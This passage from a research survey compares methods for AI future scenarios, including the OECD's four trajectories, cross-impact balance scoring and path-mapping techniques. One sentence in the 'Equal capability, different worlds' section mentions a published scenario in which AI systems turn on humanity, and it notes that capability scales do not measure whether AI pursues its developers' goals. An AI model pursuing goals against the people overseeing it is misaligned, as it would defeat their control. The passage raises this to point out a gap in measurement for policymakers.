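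The team made other changes in response to events. The 2024 American election was still undecided when the team listed it as a possible variable, but Donald Trump had won it before the scenarios were finished. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba then released competitive open-weight models. These releases suggested that the American lead might shrink and automated research might spread among more developers, so the team added an updated ending to Take-off. In the published version, a Chinese open-weight developer is close behind the American leader well before the endings separate.

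These late revisions did not go through the same review. The centre says it could include DeepSeek's release and the results of the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris only in the final rounds, without structured feedback from outside experts. It describes both as coming after its April 2025 cutoff, but its background paper cites a commentary on DeepSeek from 4 February, so the centre probably meant that they came after the November sessions.

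The centre admits that even one or two months of AI development can substantially change the expected trajectories. The structured feedback was about five months old at the cutoff, and the scenarios appeared three months later, on 10 July 2025.

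## The OECD's four trajectories, separated by the pace of progress alone

The Centre for Future Generations started with nine variables and had to discard most of the combinations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, avoided this problem by using only one variable, the pace of AI progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. With a single variable, there was no need to check whether the states of different variables were compatible.

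### Experts and evidence

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research on AI capabilities and on the inputs to AI development, using information up to October 2025. They also interviewed nine experts in computer science or robotics from Europe, Asia and the Americas, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked each expert what the best systems would and would not reliably do in 2030, and what evidence there was for and against their predictions. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios.

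The evidence on inputs favours further growth. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power used to train frontier models every year since 2010. One estimate suggests they could keep up this pace until about 2030, when electricity would begin to limit them. By then, on the same estimate, the largest training runs would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

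Whether these inputs will keep producing more useful systems is less certain. Training models to reason step by step works best where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics, and the gains may not carry over to other work. Results from studies of AI coding assistants are also mixed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, developers with an assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, but in another trial, experienced developers were about 20 percent slower with one.

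Each trajectory resolves these uncertainties differently.

| Trajectory | Computing power and data | Algorithms | Weaknesses left in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | larger training runs stop paying off, or developers run short of inputs or money | nothing as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models | unreliable answers, and a need for detailed human help |
| Slows | growth brings smaller gains, so investors hold back | gradual improvement of maturing methods | little learning after release, and robots mostly limited to controlled settings |
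| Continues | growth at current rates | advances as large as those of the past decade | imperfect learning on the job, and weaker problem-solving outside digital settings |
| Accelerates | continued growth | breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of developing AI | robots that trail people in most roles unless built for them |

Hobbs and colleagues also give a historical parallel for each trajectory. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed after its early successes, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster. These cases show that each pattern can occur, but not which one AI will follow.

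### Nine indicators

A ministry that knew only that progress had slowed would know little about what AI could do. Hobbs and colleagues therefore give each trajectory a profile of scores on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. The OECD published the indicators as a trial version in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must reliably show most of what the level describes.

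| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
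| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only two indicators, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to monitor and correct one's own reasoning), have a different level in every trajectory.

The problem-solving scale considers the kinds of solution a task requires, the range of alternatives, the expert knowledge involved and the difficulty of modelling the problem. At level 2, AI combines calculation with qualitative reasoning, for instance about space or time, to work on professional problems framed in a field's usual terms. The best systems of November 2024 reached this level through superhuman results in narrow areas such as logistics planning. Language models met some requirements for level 3, including solving problems described in ordinary language, but the OECD's experts considered them too brittle for that level because they often made up false information.

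If progress stalls, problem solving stays at level 2, where AI manages some university-level mathematics but struggles with new or changing problems. If progress slows, problem solving reaches level 3, where AI reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science as long as people define the task clearly. If progress continues, it reaches level 4, where AI surpasses experts in many forms of structured reasoning but is notably weaker in physical or complex social settings. If progress accelerates, it reaches level 5, where AI surpasses experts in almost all forms of reasoning and can revise its own strategy as circumstances change.

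Hobbs and colleagues call the scores hypothetical, and the scales used to assign them are not fully aligned. Systems begin to evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale, which they reach even if progress slows, but they stop making up answers only at level 5 of the knowledge scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales and that many researchers may disagree with its ratings. The ratings for 2024 also combine the best results of very different systems. The creativity rating of 3, for example, came from the game-playing program AlphaZero, while language models typically rated a 2.

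The four profiles assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each trajectory. In Digital-Only AI, progress continues but robots hardly improve. In Forgetful AI, poor memory holds back problem solving and social skills. These 12 profiles are a tiny selection of the 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible with nine indicators at five levels each.

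The variants also blur the boundaries between trajectories. Simple AI Agents counts as a form of stalled progress even though metacognition rises by one level, while in the slowing trajectory four abilities rise by one level. Hobbs and colleagues set no threshold between the two, so an official who saw two abilities improve would not know whether progress had stalled or was slowing.

### The pace in numbers

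The trajectories come closest to measurable thresholds in their estimates of task length. These extend METR's trends in the length of tasks that AI completes about half the time. For software, the starting point is 137 minutes, with a doubling time of seven months. (Hobbs and colleagues elsewhere give 217 minutes for GPT-5, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) After n doublings:

task length = 137 × 2ⁿ minutes

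The published estimate for continued progress, 24 days, corresponds to eight doublings over 56 months. Applying the other assumptions to the same 56 months gives the numbers of doublings below.

| Trajectory | Assumption | Doublings | Published task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | one more doubling | 1 | 4 hours |
| Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.6 | 2 days |
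| Continues | each doubling takes 7 months | 8 | 24 days |
| Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 15 | over 1 month |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so each of these days is a full 24 hours. Their 24 days are therefore about 585 hours of human work, or three and a half months in a full-time job. A reader who took them for working days would greatly underestimate what continued progress means.

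The accelerating trajectory depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Doubling times of 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on never add up to more than 70 months, so the formula predicts infinitely long tasks in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month because they doubt that the measure means much beyond that, and they call the 10 percent figure relatively arbitrary. They estimate that this future would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30 percent less time than the last, and in 2034 if it took 3 percent less.

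The estimate for stalled progress was already too low when the paper appeared in February 2026. The Government Office for Science puts METR's figure for that month at 12 hours, three times the level at which progress was supposed to stop. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this, noting that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

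The software trend doesn't represent AI as a whole either. METR's doubling times range from 2.5 months for scientific questions to 20 months for autonomous driving. Even the published 2030 estimates that assume slower progress range from one hour for navigating websites to more than a month for scientific reasoning.

### Plausible but unranked

Hobbs and colleagues don't rank the trajectories or assign them probabilities. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of them. The experts they asked gave expectations for 2030 that matched the slowing and continuing trajectories, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. Hobbs and colleagues don't report how many experts favoured each trajectory, so the answers suggest that the middle two are more likely but don't amount to a forecast.

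The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on advanced AI and its risks, used the trajectories to describe how AI might progress by 2030. It presents all four as plausible, and for each it describes AI in 2030 and how it could get there. The OECD worked with the report's team to include the scenarios, and the report's writers had commented on the OECD paper, so this is not an independent endorsement. The report lists diminishing returns, shortages of inputs, falling investment and a lack of breakthroughs as possible causes of stalled progress. Hobbs and colleagues also include public caution and government policy.

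### The case for one variable

Using a single variable avoids the step that caused the most trouble in the earlier studies, which was deciding whether conditions such as a narrow American lead and a treaty are compatible. It also means that nobody can lose a possible future by wrongly ruling out a combination. The trajectories are easy to remember and put in order. A minister can ask whether a policy would still work if progress stalled, without first learning the states of eight other variables.

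Assigning probabilities to a few mutually exclusive outcomes is easier than assigning them to hundreds of configurations. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* uses a similar design, with three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in the speed of progress. In its update of 6 August 2026, the German institute put the probability of a plateau at 5 percent. The OECD's design therefore allowed it to rank its trajectories, but it chose not to.

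The strongest argument for this approach is that other analysts can build on the result. The OECD describes its trajectories as a baseline for analysing future developments and their effects. A ministry could combine the four trajectories with two states of access to AI and two of international rivalry, which would give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations and only 20 pairs of states to check for consistency. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD has already matched its nine indicators to the requirements of different occupations. Labour economists could compare those requirements with the 2030 scores in each trajectory's capability profile to see which jobs it would affect.

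A shared baseline also needs a stable scale. The OECD based its scale on human abilities partly because they change little over time. The British capability scale had no such stable reference, and its floor had to be raised after less than three years. The OECD's scale stops at 5, so its superintelligence variant already needs scores of ">5".

### Equal capability, different worlds

If progress continues, two different worlds in 2030 could have the same nine scores and the same task lengths. In the first, two American companies control the best systems, and the United States and China are competing to use them for military advantage. In the second, anyone can download models of the same ability, and the major powers have agreed on rules for their use. A European government would worry about losing access in the first world, and about criminals whose access can't be cut off in the second.

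The pace of progress alone cannot distinguish these worlds. The eight variants don't help, because they all vary abilities. The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations distinguish such worlds by combining pace with other variables.

The indicators also don't measure whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. In the accelerating trajectory, AI works autonomously towards broad strategic goals and revises them when circumstances change. That description fits both an obedient assistant and the systems that turn on humanity in the Centre for Future Generations' Loss of Control. The omission matters because a safety report has adopted these trajectories.

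Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation, public opinion, the concentration of resources in a few companies and geopolitical fragmentation, but treat them all as influences on the pace of progress. One trajectory can therefore contain very different situations. Progress might stall because current methods have reached their limits, or because governments have stopped companies from using methods that still work. In the second case, development could resume as soon as the policy collapsed.

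This also makes the baseline harder to extend than it looks. Anyone who adds international agreement as a variable must decide whether a binding agreement is compatible with accelerating progress, and whether it was the reason progress stalled. The OECD avoided these judgements about consistency, so users of its trajectories have to make them. The appliedAI Institute is more explicit about this limit in *AI Scenarios for Europe*. It says its projections cover one central driver of future outcomes and are not full scenarios, a description that would also fit the OECD's trajectories.

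## Cross-impact balance: scoring how developments push on one another

The OECD left open whether a binding agreement would slow AI progress, or whether progress would have to slow before anyone signed one. A consistency check would not settle this either. In cross-impact balance, experts start with the causes, scoring how strongly each state promotes or hinders every other. A calculation then finds the configurations whose states support one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001, published it in 2006 and worked out its mathematics in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009).

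### How the scores add up

Scores usually run from −3, for a strong hindrance, to +3, for strong support. To test a configuration, analysts take each variable in turn and add up the scores that its states receive from the chosen states of the other variables. The configuration is consistent if no state has a higher sum than the chosen one in any variable. Let zᵢ be the chosen state of variable i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) the score from state k of variable i to state l of variable j. The condition is then

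Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)  for every variable j and every state l

An invented example has three variables: the pace of AI progress (fast or slow), rivalry between the leading powers (high or low) and an international agreement (yes or no). Weimer-Jehle recommends that a state's scores for its effects on the states of another variable add up to zero, since anything that promotes one state holds back its alternatives. With two states per variable, the second score is always the negative of the first, so the table needs only the scores for effects on fast, high and yes.

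| From | To fast | To high | To yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | | +2 | −1 |
| slow | | −1 | 0 |
| high | +2 | | −2 |
| low | −1 | | +2 |
| yes | −2 | −2 | |
| no | +1 | +1 | |

One configuration combines fast progress, high rivalry and no agreement. Fast progress receives +2 from high rivalry and +1 from the lack of an agreement, for a sum of +3, so slow progress scores −3. High rivalry also scores +3. An agreement scores −1 − 2 = −3, so no agreement scores +3. Each chosen state scores higher than its alternative, so the configuration is consistent. The sums for all eight configurations are as follows.

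| Configuration | Fast | High | Yes | Chosen states that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, high, no | +3 | +3 | −3 | none |
| fast, high, yes | 0 | 0 | −3 | yes |
| fast, low, yes | −3 | 0 | +1 | fast |
| fast, low, no | 0 | +3 | +1 | low, no |
| slow, high, yes | 0 | −3 | −2 | high, yes |
| slow, high, no | +3 | 0 | −2 | slow |
| slow, low, yes | −3 | −3 | +2 | none |
| slow, low, no | 0 | 0 | +2 | no |

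Two futures remain. In one, rivalry and rapid progress reinforce each other and keep governments from signing any agreement. In the other, an agreement restrains both, and low rivalry sustains the agreement.

A yes-or-no check would probably have kept all eight combinations, because none of these pairs is impossible. It would also have let a single excluded pair rule out a combination, whereas a larger positive score can outweigh a negative one in cross-impact balance. Fast progress works against an agreement here, but low rivalry outweighs it, so "fast, low, yes" fails only because the agreement and the lack of rivalry would slow progress. Cross-impact balance takes more work, because experts have to judge every pair of states in both directions.

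The people scoring should rate only direct influences, because the sums account for indirect ones. Weimer-Jehle demonstrates this with five acquaintances forming opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 243 configurations, of which only two are consistent. In both, two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other.

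Adding up the scores assumes that each influence works independently of the others. In the example, fast progress makes an agreement less likely by the same amount whether rivalry is high or low. Weimer-Jehle proves that the method can represent any system with a finite number of states, but an influence that depends on a combination of conditions may require extra variables.

### One changed score

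Suppose a series of accidents persuades the group that fast progress would frighten governments into an agreement. The group raises the score for the effect of "fast" on "yes" from −1 to +3. In the race without an agreement, "yes" now totals 3 − 2 = +1 and outscores "no", so that configuration is no longer consistent. "Fast, high, yes" becomes consistent instead, and "slow, low, yes" remains so.

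This revision took very little work because the group changed one number and its reason, and could leave the other judgements alone. If the British government had used such a table for its 2026 rebuild, its experts would still have had to reconsider every score involving a redefined state, but the recalculation would have taken seconds.

The new future is much less secure than the one it replaced. Its sums for pace and rivalry are both zero, so fast ties with slow and high ties with low. The method accepts ties because no alternative has a higher sum. But the two ties depend on four scores, and lowering any one of them by one point would leave "slow, low, yes" as the only consistent future. Few experts could say why they rated the agreement's effect on pace at −2 instead of −3, yet a group that chose −3 would conclude that fast progress cannot last.

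The original race was more robust to changes in the scores. The score from "fast" to "yes" could have been anything up to +1 without changing the result, and at +2 the race would have been consistent both with and without an agreement. Readers need to know these ranges at least as much as the list of consistent futures.

### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research organisation, has applied the method to the whole world. It studies the "polycrisis", its term for the way crises in different global systems aggravate one another. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 variables: the economy, types of government, world order, inequality, conflict, energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology. Five variables have five states, two have four and four have three. These 45 states give 5⁵ × 4² × 3⁴ = 4,050,000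 configurations for 2040.

The states form 916 pairs, and judging each pair in both directions takes 1,832 scores. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts can base scores on published research, consultation or their own experience. The institute has also had a language model produce a full set. The team gave a score of +3, for example, to the influence of widespread state failure on the fragmentation of the world order.

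Only 11 configurations were consistent. Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", with low growth, high inequality and various kinds of conflict. The other two are "Mad Max", a general collapse, and "Hope". In "Hope", strong democracies cooperate under common rules, inequality is low and there has been a breakthrough in clean energy, although the world still warms by 2.5 to 4 degrees.

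Ties account for much of the count of 11. The software reports a consistency value for each configuration, which is the smallest lead that any chosen state has over its best alternative. It is 2 for Hope, 1 for Mad Max and 0 for all nine versions of Illiberal Decline. These nine fall into four groups, and the members of each group differ in only one variable. In one group, for instance, two versions differ in how much the planet warms, and in another, three differ in the type of conflict. The sums for a variable depend only on the other variables, so when two consistent configurations differ in one variable, their states for that variable must have equal sums. Breaking the ties would leave at most one member of each group.

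Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. That may hold for the broad picture, since all nine describe a similar decline, but it is less reassuring for the details, where a one-point difference in a single score can change the outcome.

The team also calculates where the inconsistent configurations lead, a step called succession. The software replaces losing states with the states that beat them, recalculates the sums, and repeats this until nothing changes. The number of configurations that end at a given future is its weight. Weimer-Jehle shows that the choice of succession rule never affects which futures are consistent, but can change their weights. The 2025 version replaced all losing states at once. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) replaces only the state that loses by the most, and permits only certain moves. *Pathways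 to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) contains a later version.

| Version | Consistent futures | Weight of Hope | Weight of Mad Max or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | 11,118 | 539,844 |
| April 2026 | 11 | 51,733 | 688,451 |
| August 2026 | 10 | about 67,000 | about 677,000 |

In between, the webinar report *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025) gave Hope a weight of about 100,000. The new rule cannot explain all the changes, because the energy state in Mad Max also changed between the first two versions. Hope appears in every version, and far more configurations have always led to collapse than to Hope, but the ratio fell from almost 50 to about 10 within a year.

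The calculation does not support Homer-Dixon and colleagues' claim that the consistent futures are the world's most probable ones. A weight is a count of configurations that treats each as an equally likely starting point, and the count depends on how finely the analysts divided each variable. The scores aren't probabilities either, so no later step can turn them into probabilities.

Hope may also exist simply because of the kind of judgements the team made. Weimer-Jehle proves that if reversing the order of every variable's states leaves the scores unchanged, each consistent future has a consistent mirror image. The Cascade scores are not perfectly symmetrical in this way. But people who make many judgements like "democracy promotes peace" and "state failure promotes violence" are likely to produce one future where everything goes well and another where everything goes badly. Those judgements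 may all be correct, in which case the result shows that good developments reinforce one another. That is useful to know, but it is close to what the team assumed when scoring.

This model has no separate variable for AI. The closest is information technology, whose rollout can be limited, managed or unmanaged. The 2025 synopsis lists these states without defining them. They describe how societies introduce a technology but not how capable it is, so a managed rollout of today's systems would be the same state as a managed rollout of far more powerful ones. A managed rollout also doesn't guarantee a good future, since two versions of Illiberal Decline combine it with international war.

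The Cascade team could add AI progress as a twelfth variable. Giving it four states, such as the OECD's trajectories, would require 4 × 45 × 2 = 360 new scores and raise the number of configurations to 16.2 million. The meaning of the scores is a harder problem, because in this model a higher number stands for greater confidence that an influence exists, and a zero can mean no influence, opposing influences or great uncertainty. Many of AI's effects on war, employment or government would probably get a zero because they are so uncertain, so a large unknown effect would count the same as no effect in the sums.

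### Testing published climate scenarios

The method can also check scenarios that other people have written. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios based on four storylines about population, the economy and technology. It assigned them no probabilities and called them equally valid.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the influences between the elements of the IPCC's four storylines and found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency. They also ranked a very large number of other combinations of these elements by consistency, and found that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

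The second finding matters more for people who use scenarios, because a missing future is harder to notice than a contradictory one. The test is only as reliable as its scores, and different experts might have ranked the storylines differently. A low rank also doesn't make a storyline impossible, so the IPCC could reasonably have kept all four for planners who want to consider unlikely futures.

In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that the technique should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. Researchers used it while those scenarios were being developed. They identified 13 variables through a survey of 25 experts, obtained scores in 19 expert consultations, ranked about 1.5 million combinations, and worked with the 1,000 most consistent. Keeping this many handles the problem of ties well, because a combination that misses full consistency by one point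 stays in the analysis. More recently, Song, Zhang and Lu applied the test to scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*.

### Material for an AI matrix

Cross-impact balance is typically used in energy, climate and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a web page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart centre that developed the method. None of the cross-impact studies described here is about frontier AI, and none of the AI scenario sets described so far used the method. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* comes close in subject, exploring how harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power could make each other worse until they amount to a catastrophe. A table of scores is well suited to this kind of claim because it could show whether the harms sustain one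 another or die down.

In 2023, the British government's experts listed 14 coherent pairs, mostly for causal reasons, and these provide some of the material for a cross-impact balance. As a rough trial, if each listed pair scores +1 in both directions and every other pair scores 0, four of the 32 configurations are consistent.

| Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Closest published scenario |
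|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | controlled | high | high | high | Augmented Growth (2026), which has middling capability and access |
| high | open | low | low | low | Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) |
| low | open | low | low | low | Open Frontier (2026), which has middling use |
| high | controlled | low | high | low | Take-Off (2026) |

The trial is crude, because it gives all 14 relationships the same strength and treats one-way influences as mutual. Still, the first configuration is the only one of the four without a tie, although most of the British experts had doubted that the world would reach such a future unaided. Both findings can be right, because a future may be stable once it exists and still be hard to reach.

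The trial also shows how the method can go wrong with AI. It rejects every future that combines low capability with controlled access, including AI Disappoints, because the experts associated controlled access with high capability. But progress may stall because current techniques have reached a limit that no company or government can overcome with more effort. Analysts could represent this limit as a separate variable and score every other variable's influence on it as zero. All its states would then score equally, so the calculation would have to keep both the futures where the techniques work and those where they don't.

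### A technology that may not settle

Selecting for balance favours worlds that have settled down. AI may not settle within the period that planners care about, and the most dangerous years could come while capabilities, markets and laws are still adjusting to one another. Homer-Dixon states the method's assumption that an inconsistent world is out of balance and will tend to move towards equilibrium, but he does not say how quickly.

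His own model shows how much this matters. Its configuration for the present world is inconsistent and, left alone, moves to a future that the latest version calls "Deterioration". Anyone who had used consistency to choose plausible descriptions of the present would therefore have rejected the correct one. The succession steps don't help with timing either, because they have no duration. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* reports that Homer-Dixon calls succession only "an analogue of time" and that the model is essentially instantaneous. One step might stand for a month or for 20 years, so a scenario set for 2030 could fall within a single step.

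In the invented example, "fast, high, yes" was inconsistent under the original scores because governments would abandon the agreement. They might still take five years to do so, and a ministry would need to know what those years would be like. Leaving such cases out of a risk assessment understates the risk. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that risk estimates should be too high rather than too low, and that cross-impact methods without probabilities are problematic for this reason. Ranking configurations by consistency, as the climate researchers did, would at least retain those that narrowly fail the consistency test.

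Succession can also continue forever without reaching a consistent configuration. For example, fast progress might make governments tighten the rules, strict rules slow progress, slow progress make governments relax the rules, and loose rules let progress speed up again. None of the four configurations of pace and rules is consistent, and succession keeps cycling through them. Weimer-Jehle calls this a cyclic attractor and proves that every succession ends either in a cycle or in a consistent configuration. The weights of the 11 consistent futures in the 2025 Cascade model add up to about 3.59 million, so some 460,000 configurations presumably end in cycles. The synopsis doesn't discuss them. In an AI study, such cycles could be among the most interesting results, since they would describe governments and companies that keep reacting to each other.

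Cycles still depend on the scores staying fixed, which is doubtful for AI. Rivalry might speed up research only slightly while people do the work, but a great deal once AI systems do it. Energy researchers have dealt with similar shifts by using several tables of scores. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) describes a version in which certain variables have thresholds. If a consistent future crosses one, the experts draw up new scores for the next period, and the results form a tree of possible developments. Nobody knows in advance which thresholds will matter, so the experts may have to meet repeatedly.

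Zhao proposes simplifying this by scoring all periods at the start and linking the consistent configurations with the highest weight in each. He concedes that if the scores are symmetrical, the best and worst futures can have equal weights, and the chain might jump between them from one period to the next. He suggests adding weights by hand or letting experts vote, which brings back the kind of selection that the British office used. For AI, scoring everything at the start would also mean judging in 2026 how strongly rivalry will drive research in 2030, before the experts know whether people or machines will be doing that research.

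## From end states to paths

A configuration describes the world at one date, but not the events that led to it. Anyone who wants to change the outcome has to act while those events are still under way. Cross-impact balance can indicate which way an unstable world will move, but its results are also configurations.

### Two routes to one configuration

One configuration that remained in the invented AI example was "accelerates, few, wide, none", meaning that progress accelerates, there are at most three frontier developers, open-weight models are more than a year behind, and there is no international agreement. A world that starts with progress on trend, many developers, a narrow gap and no agreement could reach that configuration in at least two ways.

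| | Acceleration first | Acceleration last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | continues, many, narrow, none | continues, many, narrow, none |
| Step 1 | one company automates most of its research: *accelerates*, many, narrow, none | after a cyberattack, several governments separately ban the release of powerful weights: continues, many, *wide*, none |
| Step 2 | open-weight developers fall behind: accelerates, many, *wide*, none | smaller companies merge or give up: continues, *few*, wide, none |
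| Step 3 | only three companies can afford to keep up: accelerates, *few*, wide, none | the remaining three automate their research: *accelerates*, few, wide, none |

If acceleration comes first, it is also the first warning. A European government could still build on open-weight models close to the frontier, but perhaps only for a few months. Talks about an agreement would begin just when the leading company's home country had most to lose by stopping. If acceleration comes last, governments ban open weights and could block the mergers. They have time to negotiate while progress is still on trend, and eventually have only three companies to inspect. But countries that depend on open-weight models lose them at the start. These two histories lead to the same ending, unlike the Centre for Future Generations' stories, in which one opening leads to two endings.

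Three variables change, so there are 3! = 6 possible orders if they change one at a time. The group in the example excluded "few" with "narrow", which rules out the three orders in which developers drop out before the gap widens. The group also excluded "accelerates" with "binding", which is harder to defend along a path because an agreement signed during acceleration would need time to work. Excluding a pair that is implausible in a settled world in 2030 can therefore rule out a plausible path that passes through that pair in 2028.

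### Trees of successive configurations

Rhyne, Zwicky's successor, addressed paths with a method he called field anomaly relaxation. A group forms a first view of how the future might unfold and carries out a morphological analysis. It then arranges the remaining configurations in a tree, with branches from each configuration to those that could follow it.

In *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, Duczynski describes in detail how he used the method for Australian special forces. His group condensed more than 60 drivers into seven variables, including political will, regional stability and technology, which gave 14,400 possible configurations. Checking pairs for consistency left 403. Duczynski then merged similar configurations into 46 clusters, rather than reading each one as a whole as Rhyne did. Members of a cluster could differ by one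 level on at most three variables.

He had a practical reason to merge configurations into clusters, because merging reduced the number of possible transitions. Any configuration might follow any other, so n configurations have n × (n − 1) possible transitions. That is 162,006 for 403 configurations and 2,070 for 46 clusters. The 24 surviving AI configurations have 552 possible transitions, of which 116 change only one variable.

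The group followed a procedure recommended by R. G. Coyle, who published many of the method's other applications, rather than judging the transitions one by one. The participants wrote the clusters on sticky notes, put them on a wall, and moved them around while discussing which events could lead from one cluster to another. They stopped when nobody was moving the notes any more or had anything new to say.

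The published tree shows how easily such a discussion can leave a change unexplained. In one transition, the environment deteriorates to catastrophe and the Australian economy ends up weaker than its neighbours'. Duczynski suggests forest fires in Malaysia and Indonesia as a possible cause. But regional stability also changes, from "generally stable" to "cohesion", and the fires don't explain why the region would become more united. A disaster might bring neighbours together, but a group that had to give a reason for each change would have noticed that the reason for this one was missing.

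Duczynski put no dates on the tree, though his 20 narratives include them. He finally placed the eight worlds the narratives describe in a cube with axes for domestic, regional and international stability. The cube makes the worlds easy to compare but doesn't show the routes between them.

In a tree, each configuration also has only one predecessor. To show both routes to "accelerates, few, wide, none", a group would have to put that configuration on the wall twice or use a network in which branches can meet.

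### A network of technologies

In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed drawing such a network for artificial general intelligence. An earlier group had tried to draw a conventional roadmap at a workshop in 2009. Its organisers had hoped to find a single route, but they found many possible ones and could not tell at the outset which was easiest. Participants also struggled to agree on a direction because each favoured the one that suited their own design.

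Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted scenario network mapping, which List had introduced in 2005 for planning in very uncertain conditions. List's maps show events joined by causal arrows. Each event starts as the trunk of a small tree, with its causes as roots on the left and its possible results as branches on the right. Participants then connect the trees, so that one event's result becomes another's cause. They can break any event into smaller parts, and add or move events as the future unfolds.

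For AGI, the nodes are technologies instead of events, and a separate layer shows milestones. The workshop needs about 15 to 20 experts and roughly 16 hours, in four sessions:

1. Participants identify the technologies behind current AI, vote on recent milestones with stickers, and build trees around the most important ones.
2. One group works forward from today's technologies while another works backward from different visions of AGI.
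3. Everyone connects the trees with ribbon, votes on what to keep, and fills gaps between the paths.
4. They finalise the links, add future milestones, and remove the unnecessary or unpopular ones.

List's original procedure took up to four weeks. It began with influences from the past and a map of the people and organisations involved, and its last session explored their visions and worldviews. Gruetzemacher and Paradice replaced most of this with technical questions, which suits their aim of guiding research. But the resulting map has no place for a government that bans model weights or a company that buys its rival. Both routes to "accelerates, few, wide, none" include the automation of research, so a map of technologies alone might show them as the same path.

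The voting also fits poorly with the aim of finding blind spots. A path that only one participant considers promising will get few stickers, and the group may remove it before anyone has examined it. Gruetzemacher and Paradice encourage participants to be creative because later votes will remove irrelevant ideas, but those votes can also remove relevant ideas that are unfamiliar to most of the group.

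In their companion paper, *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Paradice concede that planners don't usually apply scenario mapping to the technical components of a new technology. There is little evidence that it works for AI. They held one development workshop with early-career researchers, most of whom found it very valuable, but the only map they printed is a generic diagram. They called for a workshop with leading experts, but it is unclear whether one took place or produced a map.

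### Event sequences from a planning program

A computer can search for paths if analysts first specify which events are possible and what each one changes. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, do this with automated planning, a branch of AI that finds sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. Their program looks for every outcome that a limited number of events can produce, rather than working toward a goal. Abdelwahed and colleagues write that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance return an end state, not a sequence of events. They are largely right, but they overlook Rhyne's trees.

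The analyst supplies the starting situation, the possible events, and the conditions and effects of each event. The analyst also lists the actors and what they want, the organisation's concerns, the outcome it expects, and the variables that distinguish one scenario from another. There is a limit on the number of events.

The program accepts a sequence only if it passes four tests:

- **Consistency:** no situation along the way contains incompatible states.
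- **Plausibility:** actors serve their own aims or respond to others, and the events form one connected story.
- **Relevance:** at least one of the organisation's concerns ends up different from how it started.
- **Challenge:** the outcome differs from what the organisation expected.

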